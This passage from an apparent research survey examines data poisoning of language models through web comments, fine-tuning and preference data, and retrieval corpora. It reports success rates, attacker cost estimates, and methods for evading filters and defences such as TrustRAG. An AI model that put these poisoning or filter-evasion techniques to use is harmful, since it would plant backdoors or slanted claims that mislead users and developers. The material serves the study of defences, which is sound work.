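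These filters score whole pages, so whether a comment passes depends mostly on the article above it. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted ones. One comment that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this brought no significant improvement. Rewording a comment would help little if the article was what failed.

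The team posted comments only on copies of WordPress running on their own machines, not on real websites. WordPress is the most common comment platform, and its default settings, which the team used, allow anonymous comments. Many real sites are stricter. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only about 23% let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have a chance of about 0.03% per page instead of 0.13%. Spam filters and moderators would remove more comments, and a saved copy of a page does not show what they would have blocked.

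The 0.13% figure also comes from a single open pipeline. Large AI companies run their own crawlers and don't disclose their filters, so the figure for their pipelines could be higher or lower. For example, the open pipeline's English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and a company building a multilingual model would want to keep many of those.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

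Buying an advertisement can put text on thousands of sites, but not into Common Crawl, which saves each page as the server first sends it and does not run the scripts that fetch ads. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in the archive. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad.

Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had readable text in the page itself, but it was all suggested topics from Google or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it.

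A developer may also use a language model to rewrite messy web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, the poison for a gibberish backdoor, survived in 1.2% of the pages. A trigger string for bypassing safety rules survived in 6.7%, although the harmful answer next to it survived in 70%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. A paraphrasing model keeps meaningful text and drops apparent noise, so it removes most backdoor strings but leaves most slanted opinions.

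Rewriting may even help the slanted opinion. Only 34.3% of the pages kept the brand claim in question-and-answer form, so the model had turned it into ordinary prose in nearly half of the pages where the claim survived. Hu and colleagues' planted action lasted best in ordinary prose.

### The number of comments needed

If each page an attacker tries has a probability p of carrying the text into the training data, getting n copies in takes about n / p attempts. If the attacker picks pages at random, planting the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor takes 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would post about 6,300 comments, which Graf and colleagues consider easily achievable with automated posting.

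That figure is probably too low for this backdoor. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has around 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker needs 8,400 comments in the final dataset and must try 6.5 million pages to get them there. If the developer rewrites its pages, only 1.2% of the gibberish survives, and getting even 250 documents into the dataset would require trying 16 million pages.

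Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens, and its brand preference shifted measurably when 0.001% of them were poisoned. That is 520,000 tokens, or 10,400 comments of 50 tokens each. The table extends the calculation to a run of 10 trillion tokens, closer to the scale of a commercial model, assuming either that the attacker needs the same number of poisoned tokens or that the attacker needs the same share.

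| Goal | Comments in the final data | Comments posted | Random pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, any run | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Preference shift, 52 billion tokens | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 million |
| Preference shift, 10 trillion tokens, same quantity | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 million |
| Preference shift, 10 trillion tokens, same share | 2 million | 51 million | 1.5 billion |

Common Crawl collects roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). If 3.4% of those pages take comments, there are about 68 million of them, and the attacker in the last row would have to post on three-quarters. By comparison, a quarter of a million comments is an ordinary spam campaign. Whether Pennick could influence a commercial model through comment sections therefore depends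 largely on whether the effect of planted text depends on its quantity or its share of the training data. Experiments so far have not settled this.

The theory that Halder and colleagues developed for general damage suggests one way to think about it. In their smooth model of training, a small share ε of poison moves the model's parameters by approximately

shift ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g

where g is the pull of the poison relative to the clean text, and H measures how firmly the clean text holds the parameters in place. A preference between two brands should then move in proportion to ε, so ten times as much clean text would mean about a tenth of the effect. But H is weak in directions that the clean text rarely touches. If the web barely mentions a brand, little holds the model's opinion of it in place, and a small share of poison could move it a long way. So the relevant share may be that of all text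 about the brand, in which case an obscure printer maker would need far fewer comments than Boeing. This goes beyond what Halder and colleagues tested, since they did not measure preferences.

Even a successful campaign might achieve little, because fine-tuning removed most of the shift at 0.001%.

### Planted text in real crawls

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on their websites. Two, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The team found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, and one maze page in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl.

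When the team ran maze pages through public filtering software, only 16.4% survived. That result is weak evidence of how the filters would treat a well-written false claim, because a trivial formatting change raised the share to 91.9% while the content stayed meaningless. Unmodified code from Poison Fountain passed a public code filter 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, even though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. The filters check whether a document looks like good text or code, not whether it is correct.

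Common Crawl also contains pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in huge volume. DFRLab found 37 of its English-language pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of the archive. The network's sites give crawlers a directory of their pages, which makes them easy to copy. Sites belonging to Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese operation, load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, as it does with ads. It did save Glassbridge's paid press releases, which were in plain HTML. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed one of them almost word for word when given the start.

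In the same test, Llama did not recite text from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive from 2023. DFRLab takes this as evidence that reaching Common Crawl does not guarantee reaching the model. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta's filters removed the pages, because a model can train on a text without memorising it well enough to recite it. Llama did recite one article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which had been archived at least 17 times. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's output existed, so the test could not show whether that output reaches models.

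Ordinary state media reaches training data in much larger amounts. It isn't covert, but its publishers often promote a particular view, and it shows what the filters let through. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, both already filtered, for the websites of state-funded or state-run outlets, from the BBC to RT. These sites made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking crawlers rather than from anyone planting more text. Changes in how outlets are classified also account for some of it. Under the 2022 classification, the controlled share in 2025 would be 82%.

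State media accounts for a far higher share of pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of each share comes from controlled outlets. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found a similar concentration by subject. In CulturaX, another public training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. An overall poison rate can therefore greatly understate how much of the text on one subject comes from a single interested party.

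FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same text can appear more than once. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles, of which 58 million would remain without the repeats. A planted comment that stayed online for a year could also enter the data several times. If so, an attacker would need fewer comments than the table suggests.

### Defences in collection and filtering

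Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could separate comments from the main text when extracting web pages, then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. They tested none of these changes. Deleting all comments would stop planted text from reaching training data this way, but would also remove any useful discussion. Filters currently evaluate an article and its comments together, so a bad comment can pass because the article is good.

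A developer could also track where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. That would affect about 23% of the pages with comment sections. It would not stop attackers who register accounts, or who publish on their own sites as the Pravda network does.

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as suspect. This is difficult because, as Carlini and colleagues had already pointed out, web pages have no trusted original and there is no limit to how much they may legitimately change. New comments under an article are normal, so the comparison would have to pick out unusual ones, such as similar praise for one printer appearing on thousands of unrelated sites in the same month. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, it made no difference to how much planted text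 survived, because the filter compares whole pages and the articles around the comments all differ.

Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker with one site but favour an attacker with thousands. DFRLab recommends auditing archives like Common Crawl for known propaganda sites and removing them before training. Blocking a list of domains takes little effort and works on operations already exposed. Blocking all state media would also delete more than a sixth of the Uyghur text in the multilingual dataset.

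Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment sections, so changing its default settings could reduce the attacker's options on many of them.

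## Experiments that poison fine-tuning and feedback data

Comments an attacker plants on the web are mixed with trillions of tokens of other people's text, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* that developers have made good assistants from around 10,000 conversations, so a modest number of bad ones can change how a model answers. Developers also usually train on this data several times, and the model learns from each example how to reply to a user. Adding clean examples offers limited protection. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

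Some fine-tuning and feedback data comes from anonymous volunteers on crowd-sourcing projects, and some comes from people who work for data vendors or as contractors writing and rating replies. Many developers also download free datasets posted by strangers. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, list one popular collection, OpenThoughts-114k, at about 76,000 downloads a month. Companies that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also get a little data from every user who votes.

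### Early demonstrations

Shu and colleagues tried to make models mention McDonald's. In their method, AutoPoison, the attacker takes ordinary instructions from a public training set and has GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one with a reply that mentions "McDonald's". The attacker then pairs each reply with the original instruction, so the request to include the brand never appears in the data. The researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of the training examples, and the models mentioned the brand more often as that share rose. One model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Larger models were more susceptible, and an invented brand, "Snake Emporium", had a stronger effect than the real ones. The researchers did not test any defences against the attack.

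Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned only training examples about the subject they wanted to slant. They had an OpenAI model answer questions about Joe Biden with an added instruction to be subtly negative, then deleted that instruction. With 26 such examples among 52,000, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples it reached 40%, and with 520 it levelled off at 44.5%. When they instead spread 520 poisoned replies over random instructions, as AutoPoison does, the share was only 10.5%.

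Some subjects were easier to slant than others. With 520 poisoned examples, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the pretraining text contained far less about OpenAI, then a fairly new name.

As a defence, the researchers had ChatGPT rate every training example and dropped those with low ratings. This removed most of the poison in most settings, since slanted answers tend to be of lower quality. It was less effective against praise of Biden and against either slant on abortion. Telling the trained models to avoid bias barely helped the small ones. It cut a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

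### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) varied the poison to find out what makes it work. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 ordinary tasks plus ten poisoned examples of a creative-writing task, which in the main experiments was writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned poem contained a year, an animal, a place or a person's name that the attacker wanted to appear in later poems. The prompts contained no trigger, so anyone who asked for a poem might get the planted item.

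The target was either a fixed string ("1997", "birds", "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson") or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. It appeared once or five times in each poisoned piece, and the pieces were about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long. An attack counted as successful if the target appeared at least once in a new piece. The table gives the success rate for 500-word poems, averaged over all 12 models and all four kinds of target.

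| Target | One mention per example | Five mentions per example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

Five mentions were more than twice as effective as one. With five mentions, attacks that targeted a category succeeded 77.9% of the time for years, 59.4% for places, 51.4% for animals and 12.7% for names. The poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models wrote 39 on average, most of them new, so they had learned to insert years in general. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three singers in the examples. A marketer wants one particular name, and the fixed string worked much better for that, at 50.4%.

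Some of these successes might have happened without poisoning. Sun and colleagues checked that unpoisoned models never mentioned the targets in the other tasks, but a poem can easily mention birds anyway. This might also help explain why strings that are common on the web, such as "birds" and "1997", had higher success rates than "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson". By contrast, the two 2023 studies found that it was easier to plant little-known names or slant what models said about them.

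Long outputs were harder to poison. With a fixed string and one mention, average success fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because one mention is a small part of a long text. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 1,000-word pieces that all had the target in the first fifth. Success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% for "1997" and from 15.4% to 55.6% for "Guatemala". Putting the target in the last fifth also helped (32.2% and 43.8%), so a consistent position may matter more than an early one.

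Success also depended heavily on the task. Across the 500-word set-ups, it averaged 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts, which leaves less room for additions. A request for a printer recommendation also leaves less room than a poem, but it asks for a brand name, so it's unclear from these results how well the attack would work there. Doubling the number of poisoned examples to 20 raised success in seven of eight set-ups on the hardest of these tasks. For a fixed name with five mentions, success rose from 4.8% to 28.6%. Model size had no significant effect.

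Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable set-up. An attacker who can't test the victim's model in advance should expect results closer to the averages. The poisoned models were hard to detect by ordinary testing because their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one point on average, and the target appeared in only 0.47% of their outputs on other tasks.

All of these figures come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters of three models, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think full training spreads the poison's influence too thinly. However, the LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain some of the gap. Full training does not guarantee safety, since Yan and colleagues' attack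 worked on fully fine-tuned models.

Training the model to predict the instructions as well as the replies, the only mitigation tested, reduced average attack success across three models from 38.6% to 17.7%. Success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

### Filters that search for the name

A developer could look for names that recur suspiciously often. That would catch the fixed-string poison with five mentions per example, which repeats one name in capital letters 50 times across ten examples. It would be less useful against the category version, which has no single string to count.

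Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, removed the name from the poison altogether, as Wallace and colleagues had with "James Bond", so that a search for it would find nothing. They started with sentences that contained the trigger name and carried the wrong label, then had a program replace one token at a time until the name was gone. The program chose replacements that lowered

L = L_p + λ_f L_f + λ_o L_o

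The attack computes L_p by training a stand-in model on the sentence for one step and measuring how far that step moves the model towards the attacker's label on other sentences that do contain the name. A bigger move gives a lower L_p. L_f penalises unnatural wording, L_o penalises tokens whose representations in the model are similar to the name's, and the two λ's weight these penalties. The result is a fairly fluent sentence that omits the name but has much the same effect on training as the original.

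The table shows results for the trigger "James Bond", with 50 poisoned examples in a set of film reviews. The model is RoBERTa-base, a small model that labels reviews as positive or negative. For the last column, the researchers ran several filters, removed every poisoned example that any of them flagged, and trained a new model.

| Poison | Success without filters | Success after filters |
|---|---|---|
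| Name left in | 97.3% | 14.6% |
| Wallace and colleagues' method | 73.2% | 15.6% |
| SteganoBackdoor | 93.5% | 88.1% |

The filters checked for odd wording, for predictions that changed or stayed fixed suspiciously when words were altered, and for concentrated patterns inside the model. The attack's success rate stayed above 99% after filtering in a test on offensive language that used the watch brand Patek Philippe as the trigger. The rate was lower in some other tests, such as 56.7% for "John Wick" with Llama-3.2-3B.

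The experiment used these models only to assign labels, although some can write text, so it does not show that hidden poison could make a chatbot recommend a watch. The attacker also has to know the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Poison built for RoBERTa's tokenizer worked 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa but 5.5% of the time on BERT, which has a different tokenizer. Xue and colleagues therefore advise companies to limit who knows these details. Having a second person label the data from scratch might also catch some of the poison, whatever the trigger, because the original sentences did not fit their labels.

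Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned training examples on one subject and changed a model's answers on another. They started with 1,000 questions that came with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. They picked ten organic chemistry problems from the set and had a language model blend a recommendation for NordVPN, a privacy service, into the traces. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of attack clean-label, because a person checking the answers would find them right. After training on the set, Qwen2.5-14B suggested NordVPN in 69% of answers to questions about online privacy, up from 0% before training, although none of the training questions were about that subject.

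| Planted in the chemistry traces | Questions tested | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation of an invented textbook | Chemistry study advice | 79.0% |
| Recommendation of NordVPN | Online privacy | 69.0% |
| False claim about a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43.0% |
| False claim that VPNs give complete anonymity | Online privacy | 22.0% |

Names were easier to plant than false beliefs, probably because the model had already learned correct information in pretraining that contradicted the beliefs. Training on the poisoned dataset also raised the model's scores on three science and mathematics tests by 10 to 15 percentage points, since 99% of it was good reasoning data. A developer who saw those scores would have a reason to keep the dataset.

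A filter would miss NordVPN if it searched only privacy questions, or only questions and final answers. But the blended traces that Chaudhari and colleagues show do name the product, so a developer who thought to search the full text for that name would probably find it. A privacy service would also look out of place in a chemistry problem.

Checks that don't rely on a name did poorly. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also discarded 18% of the clean ones. A second check used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each trace was. At a setting that discarded 14% of clean traces, it caught 18% of the poisoned traces in which the planted reasoning was blended in. At those rates, filtering 1,000 traces, ten of them poisoned, would discard about 139 clean traces and two poisoned ones, leaving eight poisoned traces behind. The Gemini check did better when the planted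 subject was unrelated to the problem, and when the attacker had attached the planted reasoning to the end.

When Chaudhari and colleagues trained for three more passes through clean reasoning data, the attack's success rate fell only from 81% to 80%. They may have used too few clean examples, since in Souly and colleagues' experiments, enough clean examples after the poison almost erased a backdoor. In a smaller model, preference training on mathematics lowered the success rate from 60% to 51% but also damaged the model's reasoning.

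*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that is even harder to filter. It adapts subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on output that seems unrelated to them. The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Knowing exactly how the attacker had placed the poison did not help to filter it out. Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data.

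### Votes as training data

Users who rate replies have the least control of anyone who contributes to post-training, because they choose the prompt and the vote but the model writes the reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the prompt to supply the answer too. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two prepared answers, for example that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species is known. The attacker then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. The coin flip matters because a user can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives would teach it little.

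The team fine-tuned the model Zephyr-7B on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, using KTO, a training method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false description of a wag 51% of the time, up from 5%. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt raised this to 65%.

The result was very different for open questions. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 ratings of which 2,000 were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false fact appeared in 16% of answers, but an attacker is very unlikely to be able to supply half the ratings a company trains on.

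Hillel and colleagues also tested a more privileged attacker, who writes the rated examples directly, as a contractor or data vendor might. With 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model gave the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of open ones, so preference training can plant a false claim quite easily. An ordinary user seems to have more difficulty because the votes attach to a strange prompt about a coin, and what the model learns from them carries over only weakly to a plain question. According to Hillel and colleagues, most earlier work on poisoned preference data gave the attacker control of both the prompt and the reply.

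Voting worked better when it reinforced something the model already did. After the same number of poisoned votes, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than teaching a model a new concept. The study did not test brand recommendations, but a chatbot that sometimes recommends Pennick printers may be closer to the programming case than to the wag, and a Pennick employee could upvote those replies without any coin flip.

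For false financial news, the number of poisoned votes again mattered more than their share. In multiple-choice tests, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones still produced a success rate of 73%, although the untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time. The training method may matter more. With DPO instead of KTO, the false fact about wags appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. These rates are far below 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They tested no defence. A filter could look for repeated requests to flip a coin, though varying the wording did not weaken the attack.

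### Access and checking

Public datasets are the easiest data to poison, because anyone can post one. The attack affects only models whose developers choose that dataset, and these are more likely to be small specialised systems than ChatGPT. Developers can check small datasets by hand. The 1,000 short examples in a typical run by Sun and colleagues total about 171,000 tokens, which one person could read in a day or two. OpenThoughts-114k has 228,000 entries, and reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens each, so its users have to rely on automatic filters like the ones that missed most of the blended traces.

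Vendors and contractors can get poisoned data into the training of large commercial models, but the company knows who they are and often checks their work by hand. Careful reading should catch a chemistry answer that drifts into online privacy, but is less likely to catch a slight preference. Yan and colleagues found the bias in their models' replies hard to spot without looking things up.

An attacker needs no special access to submit ratings, but the attack on open questions was weak. Outsiders also don't know how companies select and weight votes before training on them. In the experiment, all of the attacker's votes went into the training set. A company could limit how many votes it accepts from one account, and the attacker would then need many accounts to get 200 votes into the training set.

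## Laboratory attacks on document retrieval

A document planted in a searchable collection can change a model's answers without anyone training the model on it. Researchers usually study this attack on their own machines. They take a public set of passages and questions, add false documents, and count how often a model gives the answer they chose. They write the documents directly into the collection, whereas an attacker on the open web would first have to get a page indexed.

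### How a retriever chooses documents

The lists of numbers that a retriever compares are called vectors, and each usually has several hundred entries. They come from an encoder, a small neural network trained to give a question and the passages that answer it similar vectors. The operator splits the documents into passages and encodes them in advance. When a question arrives, the retriever encodes it too and scores every passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

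score(q, d) = f(q) · g(d) = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + f₃g₃ + …

Here f(q) is the question's vector and g(d) is the document's vector. Many systems scale all vectors to length 1, so the highest possible score is 1.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the question about Ostrel and Pennick printers becomes (0.6, 0.8). A review comparing the brands, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A guide to ink prices, at (1.0, 0.0), scores 0.60. The retriever sorts the passages by these scores, which don't depend on whether a passage is true, and sends the top k (often five or ten) to the language model.

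Older retrievers count shared words instead, giving rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25, and hybrid systems combine it with vectors. Some systems also add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each top-ranked passage and then reorders the passages.

### The PoisonedRAG design

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, set the pattern for later attacks. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds several two-part documents to the collection. The first part gets the document retrieved. If the attacker cannot inspect the retriever, this part is the question itself, since hardly any text matches a question more closely than its own wording. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead search for tokens that raise the similarity score. The second part is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer.

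Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, write the two conditions as quantities for the attacker to maximise. Let p be a planted document, C(q) the k documents that the retriever passes on, r the attacker's answer and a the correct one. The attacker wants to maximise

retrieval: similarity of f(q) and g(p)

generation: P(the reply supports r and not a | p is in C(q))

The similarity only has to be high enough for p to outscore the document that would otherwise have come k-th.

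Zou and colleagues usually planted five documents per question, with k also set to five. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) gives their success rate as 97%, counting every reply that contained the chosen answer. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the complete Wikipedia collections behind two sets of test questions: Natural Questions (NQ), which people had typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 92% of NQ questions and 89% to 91% of HotpotQA questions. These rates are high given that a reply counted only if it contained the wrong answer and left out the right one.

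The NQ collection has 2.7 million passages, so five planted documents are about 0.0002% of it. That small share matters little, because the retriever keeps only the few passages closest to the question, and a planted document competes only with those. Knowing the retriever's parameters didn't help the attacker much. Averaged over one undefended and eight defended systems, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% of the time with that knowledge and 53% to 54% without it.

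Sometimes only the planted documents answer the user's question. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asked how many seasons "the oc" has. The retriever returned two planted passages claiming that the television series *The O.C.* has five. Of the genuine passages, one only mentioned a catchphrase from the show, and the others were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also called OC. The model answered five, though the series has four.

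Suppose a shop's chatbot fetches five documents for the printer question. The best genuine pages, in order, are a test that favors Ostrel, a guide to paper jams that recommends neither brand, two more reviews that favor Ostrel, and a price list. Pennick's employee plants documents that begin with the customer's exact question and outrank all five. Each planted document pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine page still in the set. The table shows this example beside Wei and colleagues' measurements for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, including those on a third question set, MS MARCO, drawn from web searches.

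| Planted documents | Example: pages for Pennick / for Ostrel | Success, HotpotQA | Success, NQ | Success, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | 64% | 41% | 46% |
| 4 | 4 / 1 | 78% | 55% | 58% |
| 5 | 5 / 0 | 88% | 64% | 66% |

The measured rates rise by 8 to 17 points with each extra document, without a jump when planted documents become the majority. They are lower than PoisonedRAG's own rates because Wei and colleagues drew each document at random from three attack methods, one of them much weaker than PoisonedRAG. The retriever also didn't always fetch every planted document, although the example assumes it does.

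### One document per question

ToxicRAG, from Lu and colleagues, plants a single document per question. The document describes the accepted answer as formerly correct, recounts invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In one example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The attack tests each draft of the document by having a language model answer the question from that draft alone, and revises the draft if the model doesn't give the attacker's answer.

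| Question set | Genuine passages in the collection | Planted share of the collection | ToxicRAG success | PoisonedRAG success, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 115–127 | about 45% | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 1.1% | 61–63% | 34–43% |

The ranges cover four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The collections were tiny because Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages linked to their 100 test questions, then added 100 planted documents. In the NQ test, nearly half of the documents the retriever could fetch were planted. Success was lowest in the largest collection, though the question sets differ in other ways.

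The comparison between attacks is more informative than the success rates themselves. In the NQ test, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and only 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. A persuasive story seems to have mattered more than ranking first. ToxicRAG's lead over its closest rival is less certain. The lead was only 0 to 11 points, and when Lu and colleagues ran ToxicRAG again with the same model and retriever, its success rate on NQ was 71% instead of 88%.

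Qian also planted one document per question, but in collections of 361,000 passages for NQ and 8.8 million for MS MARCO. SilentRetrieval starts with the genuine passage that ranks first for the question. A program changes some of its words so that the passage will still rank highly after a language model adds a sentence making the false claim in the same style. The altered passage reached the top ten for 85% of NQ questions, compared with only 38% without the word changes.

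The program rejects changes that raise perplexity too much, because a defender could easily filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. The finished documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine passages. A filter with a perplexity limit of 50 caught 8.7% of the finished documents. Human reviewers flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG documents.

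SilentRetrieval succeeded on 48.6% to 57.5% of NQ questions across four models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Qian rephrased each question three times, the model endorsed the false answer every time in only 31% to 39% of cases. The second range is probably more useful, because an attacker who wants to reach many customers needs the model to give the false answer however they word the question.

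The word changes also require access to a retriever's parameters. When Qian prepared documents with one retriever and tested them on five others, success fell to an average of 39%. Success also fell from 59.8% to 41.5% as the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, a modest drop given that the planted share of the collection fell about 200-fold.

### Planted documents that differ from one another

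Five documents that make the same case in similar words are easy to spot as a group. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, sorts the fetched documents into clusters by their vectors, removes clusters whose documents are suspiciously alike, and checks what remains against the model's own knowledge. In tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 90% to about 2%. Their own attack, Divide and Doubt, is designed to get past this kind of defence.

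Four of its five documents support the wrong answer in different styles and with different arguments. A program tracks the approaches already used and rejects any document that shares too much wording with the others. The fifth document casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, for example by suggesting that a source is uncertain or covers too little, and then reports a later check that favours the attacker's answer. It never names the correct answer, because the attack would fail if the model repeated it.

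The table gives success rates on HotpotQA, averaged over three models, for an attacker who cannot see the retriever's parameters.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of similar documents | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | Removes clusters and checks for conflicts | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| RAGuard | Removes improbable text and documents too close to the question | 5.7% | 63.7% |
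| Astute RAG | Weighs documents against the model's own knowledge | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RobustRAG | Reads each document separately | 68.3% | 69.7% |

The new attack improved on PoisonedRAG most against RAGuard and made almost no difference against RobustRAG or an undefended system. Limiting shared wording accounts for much of the gain against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. In a test on one model, removing the limits cut average success against those two defences from 43.6% to 26.5%. Replacing a fifth supporting document with the doubting document raised average success from 57.4% to 64.7% across both question sets and all the defences. The whole attack's average gain over PoisonedRAG was 6.5 points on NQ and 14 on HotpotQA.

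Chen, Wei and colleagues wrote these documents without seeing any defence's decisions, so an attacker would not need to probe the target system first but would still need to get five documents into its collection.

### What the attacker knows of the question

PoisonedRAG's simplest version copies the user's question word for word, but Pennick's employee can only guess what customers will type. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a partial guess works. They used 623 questions from two collections, SciFact (scientific claims, 5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (nutrition and health, 3,633 documents). For each question, they planted five documents containing some or all of its words, followed by unrelated text. The table shows how often at least one of the five reached a hybrid retriever's top ten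 results.

| Words the attacker knows | SciFact, all questions | SciFact, long questions | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen at random | 50.7% | 39.5% | 84.8% |
| Four, chosen at random | 94.0% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| The whole question | 100% | 100% | 91.0% |

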